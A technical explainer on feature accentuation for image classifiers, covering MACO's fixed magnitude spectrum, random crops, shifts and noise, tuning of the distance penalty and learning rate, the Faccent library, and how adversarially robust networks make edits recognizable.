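If a photograph has a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, randomizing all its phases would change its pixels by a root-mean-square difference of about 71 levels. Shifting every phase by 180 degrees, the largest possible change, would give a difference of 100 levels and reverse the contrast, like a photographic negative.

The formula also shows that a learning rate chosen for noise starts can be far too large for a photograph. Fel and colleagues used a rate of 1.0 with NAdam, a relative of Adam. Such optimizers largely ignore the size of the gradient at first, so an early step at this rate turns each phase by about one radian (57 degrees). That would change the example photograph by about 48 levels, almost as much as replacing it with a plain grey picture. At Hamblin and colleagues' usual rate of 0.05, the first step would change it by about 2.5 levels.

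#### One phase touches every pixel

The four-pixel signal [1, 0, 0, 0] is the sum of a constant equal to its average, a wave with one cycle across the four pixels, and a wave with two cycles. The table shows how the signal changes when the phase of the one-cycle wave turns by 45 degrees.

| Part | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
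| Two-cycle wave | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| One-cycle wave, before | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| **Total, before** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-cycle wave, after | 0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| **Total, after** | 0.85 | −0.35 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The squares of the new values still add up to 1, as Parseval's theorem requires. But the bright pixel is dimmer, and the three empty pixels are no longer zero. Pixel 2 is now darker than black, so a program would have to clip or rescale the result. Either operation changes the magnitudes, so a finished MACO picture may satisfy the constraint only approximately.

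A local edit requires many phases to change together so that their effects cancel everywhere else. Sometimes they cancel exactly, as when the right combination of phase changes moves the bright pixel one place to the right and gives [0, 1, 0, 0]. Usually, though, the cancellation is incomplete. Suppose the intended edit is to brighten only pixel 2 by 0.1. The closest small change that keeps the magnitudes (to a first approximation) brightens pixel 2 by only 0.05 and also darkens pixel 4 by 0.05.

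If the optimizer wants to brighten pixel 1 instead, no small change will do it. All of the signal's energy is already there.

#### From four pixels to a photograph

The same thing happens in a full image. Let Δ be the Fourier coefficient of a desired small edit at some frequency, and Δ̄ its complex conjugate. The closest change that keeps the magnitude is

½(Δ − e^(2iφ) Δ̄),

where φ is the photograph's phase at that frequency. The first term is the desired edit at half strength. The second is an upside-down, left-to-right copy of the edit, also at half strength, which the photograph's phases smear over the picture. If those phases are well scattered, the smeared copy looks like noise.

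Suppose an edit would change the iguana's head by 20 grey levels, and the head covers 1% of the image. The constrained version changes the head by about 10 levels and adds a texture of about 1 level to the whole picture, which few people would notice. If the edit covers a quarter of the image, the added texture is about 5 levels, which people could well see on a plain background. The texture would probably be uneven, because edges in real photographs line up many phases.

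Some of the change usually has to fall outside the head, whichever edit is chosen. Keeping the magnitude spectrum of a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels means preserving about 25,000 independent magnitudes, but an edit confined to 1% of the image can adjust only about 500 pixel values. Except in special cases, 500 unknowns can't satisfy 25,000 equations.

These calculations predict weaker edits with some noise around them, which is what Hamblin and colleagues saw. This explanation is an inference, though, and neither they nor Fel and colleagues tested it. The calculation assumes small changes and finds the closest allowed image in pixels, whereas the accentuation runs penalized distance inside the network. That penalty would discourage background texture, but it might also weaken the edit further. The difference could also have a simpler cause, such as a learning rate that suited Fourier coefficients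 better than phases.

One way to test this explanation is to let each magnitude differ from the seed's value by up to, say, 10%, and then widen that margin. If the edits become stronger and the backgrounds cleaner as the margin grows, the fixed magnitudes are the likely cause.

### A natural spectrum without a natural image

The magnitude constraint rules out an unnatural amount of energy at any frequency, but most of the images that satisfy it look like clouds or static. The phase-scrambled iguana satisfies it too. Scrambling leaves phases like those of stationary noise (noise with the same statistics everywhere), which are random and carry no information, according to *Spectral Characteristics of Noise*, a teaching page from Stanford's CCRMA. The constraint therefore ensures much less than Fel and colleagues claim when they write that it makes their pictures "lie in the space of natural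 images".

Keeping the magnitude spectrum doesn't rule out adversarial examples either. The changes that Szegedy and colleagues found averaged less than 2 grey levels, and turning every phase in the example photograph by about 2 degrees changes the image by that much. The low magnitudes at high frequencies do little to limit such changes. If magnitudes fall as 1/k, the finest detail, between 56 and 112 cycles per image width, accounts for about 19 of the 50 grey levels of contrast. Changing only those phases could move the image by up to 38 levels. A run that starts from a photograph therefore still needs a distance penalty or random transformations, even though MACO was designed to work without a penalty when starting from noise.

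A picture with hallucinated or repeated features can also satisfy the magnitude constraint, which limits how much fine detail the picture contains but not whether that detail forms one eye or a dozen. Görgün and colleagues report highly repetitive patterns in MACO's class pictures as well as in the Fourier ones.

The constraint is also an equality, so it requires detail as well as limiting it. A picture of a white shark in open water would be mostly smooth, but the ImageNet average includes the energy of grass, fur and gravel, so a MACO picture of the shark has to contain that much fine detail too. The extra detail has to go somewhere in the image, which may be one reason the pictures benefit from a transparency mask. Taking r from the seed avoids this mismatch as long as the edit resembles the photograph. If the target is a school bus, however, the image of the bus must still have the iguana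 photograph's magnitude at every frequency.

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture, such as one that exposes a spurious feature, may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images. For example, if a network had learned to recognize a class by a fine, regular grid left by a camera, a faithful accentuation would need to strengthen that grid. MACO would prevent this unless the photograph already contained enough energy at the grid's frequencies.

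### Photograph starts on deeper networks

Hamblin and colleagues suggest that MACO may suit models deeper than InceptionV1, but their published comparison of coordinates covers only InceptionV1. For AlexNet, VGG11, SqueezeNet and ResNet18, they kept their InceptionV1 settings and adjusted only λ and the penalty layer. None of these networks is a transformer, although the excess high frequencies that motivated MACO appeared in one.

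Since 2024, no one seems to have published a direct comparison of MACO and Fourier coordinates starting from photographs on a deeper network. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* used phase-only coordinates on photographs, but its mixed recipe doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed magnitudes.

The results from noise starts can't settle the question. A run from noise has to create a whole picture over hundreds of steps, which gives high frequencies time to build up. An accentuation starts with a natural spectrum and usually stops after about a hundred steps, and a distance penalty keeps it near the photograph. It may therefore never develop the excess high frequencies that MACO removes, even on a transformer.

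After an ordinary Fourier accentuation, a program can easily compare the result's magnitudes with the seed photograph's. If they are close at high frequencies, MACO has little to correct and would probably only weaken the edit. If the result has much more high-frequency energy, keeping the photograph's magnitudes, or at least capping the result's, is worth trying.

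## Averaging over random crops, shifts and noise

MACO's fixed magnitudes gave a clear advantage to images started from noise only when the program also cropped the image at random and added noise. Accentuation in ordinary Fourier coordinates uses random transformations too. At each step, the program transforms copies of the image, passes them through the network, and computes how to change the untransformed image, which is also the one it shows at the end.

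### The expected response

With random transformations, the program maximizes

E[f(τ(x))],

which is the feature's response averaged over all the transformations τ that it might draw. In accentuation, the distance penalty is part of the same average. Computing this average over every possible crop would take far too long, so at each step the program draws a batch τ₁, …, τₙ and uses the mean of their gradients:

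(1/n) Σ ∇ₓ f(τᵢ(x)).

The random error of this estimate shrinks as 1/√n, so a batch of 16, the size Hamblin and colleagues use, has a quarter of the error of a single draw.

Averaging changes which edits are worth making. Suppose one faint pattern raises the response by 8 at one of eight alignments with the network's pixel grid and by nothing at the other seven, while another raises it by 2 at every alignment. On an unshifted image, the first pattern can give the larger gain. Averaging over all eight alignments reduces its gain to 1, while the second pattern's stays at 2. If the distance penalty for each pattern is 1.5, only the second is now worth adding.

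### Eight shifts of a fixed pattern

Patterns that depend on alignment arise partly from the way convolutional networks shrink an image. Many layers apply their filters only at every second position, or pool neighbouring values into one, so some pixels influence the result more than others. *Feature Visualization* reports that each such layer creates a checkerboard pattern in the size of the gradient. The paper says that the formation of high-frequency noise is not fully understood, but describes these layers as an important part of the cause.

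Random shifts, also called jitter, can average such a pattern away. Let G(i) be the gradient at position i of the network's input, and suppose for now that G doesn't depend on the image. Shifting the image right by s pixels moves image pixel i to input position i + s, where it receives the gradient G(i + s). Averaging over shifts of 0 to 7 pixels gives pixel i the mean of G(i), G(i + 1), …, G(i + 7).

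A wave with a period of 8 pixels completes one full cycle over those eight positions, so its mean is zero. A wave with a period of 64 completes only an eighth of a cycle and keeps about 97% of its strength. For a period P and n shifts, the remaining fraction is

|sin(nπ/P) / (n sin(π/P))|.

| Period in pixels | Left after 8 shifts | Left after 32 shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 or 8 | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 64% | 0% |
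| 32 | 90% | 0% |
| 64 | 97% | 64% |

Periods that don't divide the number of shifts cancel less neatly. A period of 5, for example, keeps 20% after eight shifts.

A network that halves its resolution five times, from 224 positions across to 7, can leave patterns with periods of up to 32 pixels. Eight shifts would hardly weaken the longest of these. This may be one reason why deeper networks need more and stronger transformations, which Fel and colleagues describe as commonly known.

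Shifting an image also leaves a gap at one edge, and filling it with grey would create an artificial border. Fort and Whitaker avoid this by optimizing a larger, 336-pixel-wide image and passing a different 224-pixel window of it to the network each time. They then keep only the centre.

### Patterns that move with the image

The calculation above assumed that the gradient stays still while the image moves, but in a convolutional network much of the gradient moves with the image. The network applies the same filters everywhere, so if the iguana's eye shifts by three pixels, the gradient around the eye largely shifts with it. The part of the gradient that moves with the image is the same for every shift in the photograph's coordinates, so averaging leaves it unchanged, whatever its period.

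Suppose the gradient contains stripes with a period of 8 pixels, and 70% of their strength is tied to the grid while 30% moves with the image. Averaging over eight shifts removes the 70%, but no number of shifts will remove the rest. The remainder may be useful, such as the edges of the iguana's scales, or it may be adversarial noise, and shifting doesn't separate the two.

Rotation and scaling disturb some of these moving patterns. Enlarging the image by 10% turns a period of 4 pixels into 4.4, which matters if the network responds only to a narrow range of periods. Rotating a 224-pixel image by 5 degrees about its centre moves the pixels at the middle of each edge by about 10 pixels, while those near the centre hardly move. *Feature Visualization* reports that even small random shifts, rotations or changes of scale are very effective, especially when combined with a general restraint on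 high frequencies.

### What small crops add

A random crop shifts and enlarges the image. The program cuts a box out of the image and resizes it to fill the network's input. A box a quarter as wide as a 224-pixel image holds 56 by 56 pixels, and the program enlarges it fourfold.

A wave with 64 cycles across the whole image has only 16 across the crop, so layers that respond to larger shapes can respond to it. Each image pixel also covers about 16 input positions and receives roughly the sum of their gradients. Input patterns with a period of 2 or 4 pixels mostly cancel in that sum. Small crops should therefore help the optimizer sharpen real detail while suppressing the finest grid noise.

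Hamblin and colleagues compared ranges of crop sizes and found that smaller crops made accentuations crisper. They describe the feature detector and the distance penalty as zooming in together to make local edits. But using only small crops produced tiny hallucinations all over the picture, a serious fault in accentuation because the user wants to know how the network responds to the whole photograph. Using the full range of crop sizes at every step gave the best balance, which they judged by eye from a small set of example photographs.

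An example with invented numbers shows how the tiny hallucinations could arise. Suppose the "terrapin" logit responds strongly to a turtle's head about 60 pixels wide at the network's input. In a crop a tenth as wide as the photograph, a 6-pixel head is enlarged to that size. Each such crop covers only a hundredth of the picture, so the expected response keeps rising as the optimizer adds heads in more places, though each head is still just 6 pixels wide in the full photograph. If crop widths instead range evenly from 5% to 99% of the photograph's width, only about one crop in twenty is a tenth of that width or smaller. The tiny heads then add little to the average, and edits that raise the logit at several crop sizes add more.

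Crops may also encourage the repetition that spoils many pictures made from noise. A crop a quarter as wide as the image, placed at random, includes the central pixel only 11% of the time. An object that appears once will be missing from most crops, but if copies fill the picture, nearly every crop contains one. This would fit the repetitive patterns in pictures made with MACO, which uses small crops. Crops can't be the whole explanation, though, since Görgün and colleagues say such patterns were already a problem in the early methods.

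### Features at a single position

Large transformations cause a different problem when the feature is one neuron at one position, because such a neuron responds only to a limited patch of the image. If that patch is 40 pixels wide and a pattern fills it, a 16-pixel shift moves two fifths of the pattern outside the patch. Hamblin and colleagues therefore kept every crop at least 60% as large as the image for single neurons in InceptionV1, but allowed crops as small as 5% for logits.

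*Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) describes a similar adjustment for shifts. It used no jitter for two early blocks of the network, a jitter setting of 4 for the next part, and the usual 16 for the remaining blocks. With strong jitter, the finished picture did not reliably excite the central neuron, so the researchers accepted some loss of interpretability to get more accurate activations. This shows that more jitter isn't always better, although the paper reports it as a choice of settings, without a measured comparison.

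### Where the crops fall

MACO's original crops favoured the centre of the image. This makes sense for an image that starts from noise, because it doesn't matter where the object forms. In a photograph, an object such as an iguana may be near an edge, so Hamblin and colleagues drew the crop positions uniformly.

A strong centre bias would prevent some regions from changing. Suppose every crop is a quarter as wide as the image, and its midpoint falls in the middle third in each direction. No crop then reaches the outer 21% on any side, so the optimizer can change only the central 34% of the image's area. A reader might conclude that the network had not responded to an iguana's tail in the corner, when no crop had included it.

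Uniform positions reduce this problem but don't remove it. A crop has to stay inside the image, so fewer crops cover the edges. With crops of the same size, a pixel halfway up the image and 5% of the width from the left edge is in about 2% of crops, compared with 11% for the central pixel. The larger crops in a full range of sizes even this out, because a 99% crop includes almost the whole image.

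### Using the same transformation on both images

To compute the accentuation loss, the program applies the same τ to the photograph and the edited image, then measures the distance between them. Hamblin and colleagues describe this as a distinctive feature of their approach. If each image had its own random crop, the program might compare the iguana's head with its tail, and the distance would be large even if the two images were identical.

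Unpaired transformations would also pull the edited image away from the photograph. Suppose the penalty is the squared pixel difference, and the program shifts each image independently by 0 to 7 pixels, with pixels that leave one side re-entering at the other. The image with the smallest expected penalty is then an average of many shifted copies of the photograph, which is blurred. It keeps about 95% of the amplitude of a wave with a period of 64 pixels and none of a wave with a period of 8. If the iguana's scales repeated every 8 pixels, erasing them would lower the expected penalty.

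Unpaired noise would almost eliminate the penalty for small edits, which are enough to produce adversarial noise. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the program adds separate noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about 5 grey levels, to each of two identical colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Their Euclidean distance is then about 11. If an edit moves one of them by a distance of 1, the total rises only to √(11² + 1²), or about 11.05.

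Adding the same noise to both images doesn't change their pixel difference, which still equals the full edit. The noise cancels only approximately in the difference between their activations, because the network is nonlinear.

### Noise in accentuation

Adding random noise smooths the expected response. Suppose the response ripples as a pixel value changes, with one full cycle every 10 grey levels. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 levels removes more than 99% of that ripple from the expected response. Noise therefore discourages edits that work only when pixels have exact values.

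Hamblin and colleagues found that accentuation works well without any noise, so they left their noise comparison to an appendix. With their distance penalty in place, some noise tended to concentrate the edits in fewer areas. When they added a lot of noise, the penalty dominated and the photograph stopped changing visibly.

They don't explain these effects, but the cut-off described earlier suggests a reason. Moderate noise hides faint evidence for a feature, such as a slight texture in the background, but not strong evidence, such as the outline of a head. The expected response then depends mostly on edits to the areas with strong evidence. Heavy noise hides the strong evidence too, so no edit raises the expected response by as much as it raises the penalty. Noise probably weakens the penalty less, because both images contain the same noise and their activations in an early layer still differ.

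The right amount of noise therefore depends on the rest of the method. When Hamblin and colleagues tested different values of λ, they used noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Fort and Whitaker used 0.2, about 51 grey levels, but their objective has no distance penalty that could serve the same purpose.

### What random transformations leave open

An image is robust to augmentation if the network's response to it stays high under crops, shifts and noise. Adversarial robustness is a property of the network, meaning that no small change to an image, even the worst one an attacker can find, alters the output much. Random transformations during accentuation don't change the network's weights, so they don't make it adversarially robust.

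In the linear example from the discussion of adversarial noise, moving every pixel value one grey level in the favoured direction raised the response by about 590m, where m was the size of each weight. Random noise of 51 grey levels would typically move the same response up or down by only about 78m, and its effect would average out to zero over many draws. In a purely linear network, the adversarial change would therefore still raise the average response, even under very strong noise. Real networks are less simple, but random tests can still miss a direction that an optimizer finds easily.

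Random transformations also do not keep the image near the photograph. The photograph x₀ does not appear in E[f(τ(x))], and a large, clear hallucinated school bus raises the "school bus" logit under most crops and shifts. Averaging may even favour the hallucination over a faint change, because a whole bus still raises the logit under more transformations. Hamblin and colleagues made 1,751 accentuations at each of five values of λ, using the same crop and noise settings throughout. At λ = 0, the network's internal activations moved away from those of natural images and towards those of pictures optimized from noise.

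When optimization starts from noise on deeper networks, transformations are no longer enough to produce even a clear picture. Fel and colleagues say that the earlier Fourier method needed at least a dozen transformations on networks such as VGG, and that it fails on modern networks no matter how many are applied, but they don't report a test that gradually increases the number. They suspect that high frequencies eventually get past the Fourier weights. If so, random shifts may not stop them either, because a pattern that moves with the image survives shifting. Transformations still helped somewhat on a modern network, improving the Fourier pictures of FlexiViT in the MACO ablation.

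### Separate tests of crops, shifts and noise

The MACO ablation is also the most useful published test of individual transformations. It removed first the crops and then the added noise. However, all its pictures started from noise rather than a natural image.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly tested transformations in combination. Fort and Whitaker call random shifts and pixel noise crucial, but don't show results with only one of them removed. Wybitul and colleagues gave every image in a batch its own random shift and noise, but did not vary either one separately. They also describe the method they borrowed from Fort and Whitaker, including its transformations, as essentially an adversarial attack.

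When optimization starts from a photograph, the evidence on crop size and noise comes mainly from Hamblin and colleagues' visual comparisons on InceptionV1. A useful follow-up would keep the seed, coordinates and penalty fixed on a recent transformer and remove crops, shifts and noise one at a time. This test would be especially useful on transformers because they cut the image into fixed patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide. Shifts that cover a whole patch should reduce any noise tied to the patch grid, but nobody appears to have measured by how much.

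## A complete run: the order of steps and the settings

Accentuating a photograph requires the photograph, a network, a feature and a value for λ. *Feature Accentuation* gives enough detail to reconstruct the other settings and the order of steps. A run for a class logit, such as "terrapin" for the iguana photograph, goes as follows.

1. Encode the photograph x₀ as weighted Fourier coefficients z.
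2. Decode the current z into an image x. The first time, this gives back the photograph.
3. Draw 16 random transformations. Each consists of a crop box, between 5% and 99% of the image's size and at a random position, and some faint random noise.
4. Apply each transformation to both x and x₀, with the same box and the same noise.
5. Run the 16 pairs through the network. For each pair, record the logit of the edited crop and the distance between the two crops' activations in the layer mixed3a.
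6. For each pair, subtract λ times the distance from the logit. Average the 16 results.
7. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to z, and let the Adam optimizer update z.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 until Adam has made 100 updates.
9. Decode the final z and show the whole image, without any crop or added noise.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and there are only two pairs, with logits of 9 and 5 and distances of 20 and 10. The pairs score 9 − 2 = 7 and 5 − 1 = 4, and the program tries to raise their average, 5.5. It has to measure each distance before averaging. If it averaged the activations over the crops first, an increase in one crop could cancel a decrease in another, and the penalty would count neither change.

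A run processes 1,600 edited crops forwards and backwards through the network. The program can't compute the photograph's activations once and reuse them, because the crops change at every step. But it has to run the photograph's crops only as far as mixed3a, without computing a gradient for them. Hamblin and colleagues used two GeForce RTX 2080 graphics cards for their experiments, including an experiment that took 8,755 runs.

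### Settings for logits and single neurons

The table gives the settings Hamblin and colleagues used on InceptionV1 for class logits and for single neurons in the later block mixed4e.

| Setting | Class logit | Single neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Adam updates | 100 | 100 |
| Learning rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Transformations per step | 16 | 16 |
| Smallest crop | 5% | 60% |
| Added noise | Gaussian and uniform, 0.02 | Gaussian and uniform |
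| Penalized layer | mixed3a | mixed3a |
| λ | 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 compared | 0.1 |

The noise strength is a standard deviation, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For single neurons, the program raises the response at one position in mixed4e but still measures the distance over all of mixed3a. The larger minimum crop keeps the relevant part of the image within the neuron's receptive field.

There is no standard λ for logits. The five values in the table come from an experiment on the effect of λ, and the researchers used 0.1 for their test with randomized weights. A value that works for one kind of feature may not work for another, because λ weighs the distance against the response. If one feature's responses are ten times as large as another's, the first feature needs ten times the λ for the same balance.

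### Masking the finished image

Hamblin and colleagues also recommend hiding the parts of the result where the original photograph had little evidence for the feature. They measured this evidence with Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, for logits, and with the channel's activation map for a channel inside the network.

Heatmap programs usually scale each map to its own highest and lowest values, so even a photograph with no trace of the feature gets a bright spot somewhere. Hamblin and colleagues instead pool the heatmap values from many natural images and choose two percentiles of the pool, P₁ and P₂. A region with value u gets the opacity

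(u − P₁)/(P₂ − P₁),

cut off at 0 and 1. If P₁ is 2 and P₂ is 10, a region with a value of 6 is half visible, and one with a value of 1 is hidden. A photograph can therefore end up completely hidden or completely visible. The mask affects only what the viewer sees, so it can't repair a run that went wrong.

### Why the learning rate has to be small

Hamblin and colleagues observed that, with a learning rate suited to starting from noise, the image could depart drastically from the photograph in the first few steps and "never make it back". They illustrated this with "hummingbird" pictures at two learning rates, and the smaller rate kept the result similar to the seed.

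A large first step is harmless when optimization starts from noise, because there is no picture to lose, but it can damage a photograph. The penalty has no effect on this step because the edited image is still identical to the photograph, so the distance between them is zero. Adam's first step moves every coefficient by about the full learning rate, almost regardless of λ.

(The zero distance can also cause a programming error. The slope of a square root is infinite at zero, so a distance formula written out by hand may give an undefined gradient on the first step. Adding a tiny constant under the root prevents this.)

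The penalty starts to pull after the jump, with the same strength at any distance. Because the distance is unsquared, moving one unit farther in mixed3a raises the penalty by λ whether the image is 1 unit from the photograph or 100. A squared penalty would pull a hundred times as hard at 100 units as at 1.

A one-dimensional example with invented numbers and λ = 1 shows how a run can get stuck. The response rises by 2 per unit up to a small peak 0.2 units from the photograph, then falls. From 1.5 units onwards it rises again, by 3 per unit, to a large peak at 3 units. Plain steps of 0.05 take the image to the small peak, where it stays. A first step of 2 units puts the image on the slope of the large peak, where each further unit adds 3 to the response and only 1 to the penalty, so the image keeps moving up the slope, away from the photograph.

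If the learning rate is very small, the photograph barely changes. Adam moves a coefficient by roughly the learning rate at most in each step, so 100 steps at 0.05 can move it about 5 units, while 100 steps at 0.005 can move it only about half a unit. This is easy to mistake for the effect of a large λ. If the photograph still doesn't change with λ set to zero, the penalty is not the cause.

### Finding the sensitive region of λ

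Hamblin and colleagues call the middle range of λ, where its value visibly affects the result, the "sensitive region". The final distance in the penalized layer levels off on either side of this region, so a program can find it without anyone looking at the pictures.

The procedure first runs the accentuation with an extremely small λ and an extremely large one, and records the final distance each time. All other distances fall between these two. It then tries intermediate values of λ until the final distance is clearly between the two extremes.

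Because λ can range over many powers of ten, it makes sense to search by halving the range of exponents each time. Suppose the distance is 200 at λ = 10⁻⁶ and 4 at λ = 10⁶. The middle exponent is 0, and λ = 1 gives a distance of 198, so the penalty is too weak. The next midpoint, between 0 and 6, is 3, and λ = 1,000 gives a distance of 5, so the penalty is too strong. The midpoint between 0 and 3 is 1.5, and the fifth run, with λ at about 32, gives a distance of 110, about midway between 4 and 200. The distance measures how far the image moved, not how good it looks, so someone still has to look at a few results near that λ.

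Repeating the search for every photograph would be slow, so Hamblin and colleagues tested whether they could reuse the same λ across images. They accentuated 50 random images towards each image's second-highest logit in InceptionV1 and in VGG11, with λ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶. The sensitive region differed between the networks but varied much less between images. They concluded that one search is often enough for a given network and layer, and they reused their own λ values on that basis.

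The difference between networks is expected, because the scale of a layer's activations is partly arbitrary. If we multiplied all the activations in the penalized layer by 10 and divided the weights applied to them by 10, the network would give the same outputs, but every latent distance would be ten times as large, and λ would have to be a tenth of its old value.

The agreement between images is encouraging, but the test has limits. Hamblin and colleagues rescaled each image's distances to between 0 and 1, so the test compares where λ takes effect, not how far each photograph moves. They also used logits that each photograph already excited strongly. A logit that the photograph suppresses, like "school bus" for the iguana, might need a different λ. Changing the penalized layer or the coordinates also calls for a new search for λ.

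### Other networks

Hamblin and colleagues tested the recipe on AlexNet, VGG11, SqueezeNet and ResNet18. They set λ within each network's sensitive region and applied their quarter-depth rule to the ReLU layers, which set negative values to zero. They judged the recipe effective on all four networks, based on several example pictures for each rather than scores.

They show no examples from vision transformers, and their rule for the layer can't be applied literally there because vision transformers usually have no ReLU layers. The obvious equivalent in a 12-block transformer would be the output of the third block, but this is a guess.

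Later tests come mostly from neuroscience, where researchers use accentuation to find out what drives brain activity. They record responses to photographs and fit a weighted sum of a network layer's activations to predict those responses. The weights form a direction in that layer, so the accentuation program can treat them like any other feature.

Prince, Park and colleagues (2024) did this in *Dissecting visual population codes with brain-guided feature accentuation*, using human brain scans and an AlexNet trained without class labels. In a photograph of several people in a room, accentuating the direction for a face-selective brain region exaggerated the faces and left the background almost unchanged. When they used the direction for a scene-selective region instead, the people disappeared and the walls were emphasized.

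They also suppressed features by flipping the sign of the response in the objective. The penalty has to keep its sign, or the optimization would push the image away from the photograph. On 50 photographs, the edits raised or lowered the activity predicted for a second person as intended, but nobody had yet viewed the edited pictures in a scanner.

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) included that step in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, a study with monkeys that compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one. From each of ten photographs, they made 11 versions meant to lower, maintain or raise a recording site's response by set amounts, then showed them to the monkeys. In the first monkey, the average correlation was 0.855 for images from the robust network and 0.470 for those from the standard one, compared with 0.711 and 0.308 in the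 second.

These correlations measure control over the brain, not how natural the images look. But the standard network's edits appeared to involve recognizable textures, such as hair and fur, so the method produced more than invisible noise on a network deeper than any in the original paper.

A conference abstract by Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes an experiment with ten networks, including AlexNet, ResNet and vision transformers, and recordings from five macaques. Some of the networks were adversarially trained, and their edits looked more "shape-like", while edits from the others looked more "texture-like". So accentuation has been run on transformers, and some of the results changed visibly. But neither 2025 abstract gives the learning rate, λ or penalized layer, or compares constraints, so a transformer user still has to find suitable settings by trial.

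### The Faccent library

Hamblin and colleagues released their code as Faccent, a library that extends Lucent. Lucent is an unofficial adaptation of the feature-visualization library Lucid for PyTorch, a neural-network framework. In mid-2024, Lucent was still labeled "pre-alpha" in its own description. It is unclear how well either Faccent or Lucent works with current versions of PyTorch.

A good first test of a new Faccent installation is a run of zero steps, which ought to return the photograph unchanged. A good second test is a run on InceptionV1 with the published settings, because the paper's pictures show roughly what to expect. Another network is worth trying only after these tests, because a poor picture there could come from the settings, the network or the software.

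### What the picture looks like when a setting is wrong

| Appearance | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The image differs from the photograph before the first update | The encoding is wrong, often because the program didn't divide by the frequency weights |
| The scene turns into a different picture within a few steps | The learning rate is too high |
| New objects or patterns cover the scene | λ is too low |
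| Objects change shape or extra ones appear, even with λ in its sensitive region | The penalized layer is too deep |
| Nothing visible changes | λ or the added noise is too high, or the learning rate is too low |
| A faint pattern covers the background | The penalty measures distance in pixels |
| Fine speckle appears at every λ | The program optimizes pixels instead of weighted Fourier coefficients |
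| Edits look slightly grainy and low in contrast | The program optimizes only the phases |
| Tiny copies of an object are scattered about | All the crops are small |
| Edits lack sharp detail | All the crops are large |
| The image changes, but a single neuron doesn't respond more | The crops or shifts move the pattern out of the neuron's view |

A picture can stay unchanged even when the settings are right. Hamblin and colleagues point out that a photograph won't change if it is already at a local peak, where it shows the feature as strongly as any nearby image. If the feature's response starts high and stays there even with λ at zero and a learning rate that changes other photographs, the photograph is probably at such a peak.

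## Why the same constraint gives noise on one network and visible change on another

With a pixel penalty, optimizing an image on InceptionV1 produced faint patterns across the background. On some other networks, the same kind of penalty produces recognizable edits. The linear analysis of the penalty allows both outcomes, because the best small change follows the pixel gradient g, which depends on the network's weights. Researchers who want a more meaningful gradient can therefore keep the same constraint and train the network differently. The best-studied way to do this is adversarial training.

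### Training on the worst nearby image

Ordinary training lowers the average loss L(x, y), a number that is large when the network gives photograph x a low score for its correct label y. Adversarial training lowers the largest loss that a small change δ can cause:

minimize E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y)].

With the weights fixed, the program takes a few gradient steps to find a harmful change within a distance ε of the photograph. It then updates the weights so that the changed image gets the photograph's label, and repeats. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used seven gradient steps and ε = 3 for ImageNet. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a distance of 3 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image moves each value by about 2 grey levels out of 255.

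An invented example shows how adversarial training changes the gradient. Suppose two patterns of pixels separate iguanas from terrapins. The classes lie 20 units apart along the first, the outline of the head, but only 1 unit apart along the second, a faint texture. An ordinary classifier can use both, and it may give the texture a large weight to make up for its faintness. But a change of 3 units is more than enough to replace an iguana's texture with a terrapin's, while it moves the outline less than a sixth of the way. A classifier that relied on the texture would misclassify such images, so adversarial training reduces that weight.

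Gradient ascent on the ordinary classifier would mostly add texture, because its large weight on texture makes the response rise steeply as texture increases. On the robust classifier, adding texture would raise the response only a little, and the most effective change would alter the outline.

### Edits within a pixel budget

Santurkar and colleagues edited images with a hard limit on pixel distance instead of a penalty. After each gradient step, the program pulls the image back to the limit if it has moved too far from its starting point. In the linear case the best change is εg/‖g‖, which has the same direction as the best change under a pixel penalty.

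Their editing budgets were much larger than the training budget. The last column of the table spreads each budget evenly over the image.

| Use | Budget | Typical change in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ImageNet | 3 | 2 |
| Generating a picture of a class from a random, blurry seed | 40 | 26 |
| Turning one class into another, such as horse into zebra | 60 | 39 |
| Demonstrating class maximization on photographs | 300 | 197 |

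A budget of 300 hardly restricts the image, since no valid image is more than 194 units from plain mid-grey. The results of that demonstration still resembled the target classes. A robust network therefore makes the change recognizable even under a very loose distance limit, but something else has to keep the image close to the photograph.

One of their tools, feature painting, came close to accentuation five years before *Feature Accentuation*. It starts from a photograph x₀ and maximizes

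R_f(x) − λ‖(x − x₀) ⊙ (1 − m)‖,

where R_f is one activation in the last layer before the logits. The mask m is 1 in a region that the user selects and 0 elsewhere, so the penalty applies only to changes outside that region. Users could paint grass or sky into part of a photograph this way. The method used no frequency weights and no distance measured inside the network. On InceptionV1, optimizing pixels gave noise even with a latent penalty.

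In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) also write that raising a class probability on a robust classifier adds meaningful features of that class, while doing the same on an ordinary classifier leads to "imperceptible and meaningless modifications".

Other researchers used robust networks for explanation. Augustin and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, extended the case for robustness to images from outside the training distribution. Boreiko and colleagues worked on counterfactual explanations, which show how a photograph would have to change for the classifier to choose another class. Their preference for p = 1.5, discussed earlier, makes sense because edits on a robust network are already recognizable, so adjusting where they fall is worthwhile.

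Robust training lowers accuracy. Santurkar and colleagues' ImageNet network classified only 45% of images correctly. As a compromise, *MAGIC* (2022) offers a "quasi-robust" classifier trained with a small ε, and reports that it keeps a high accuracy and can still synthesize images.

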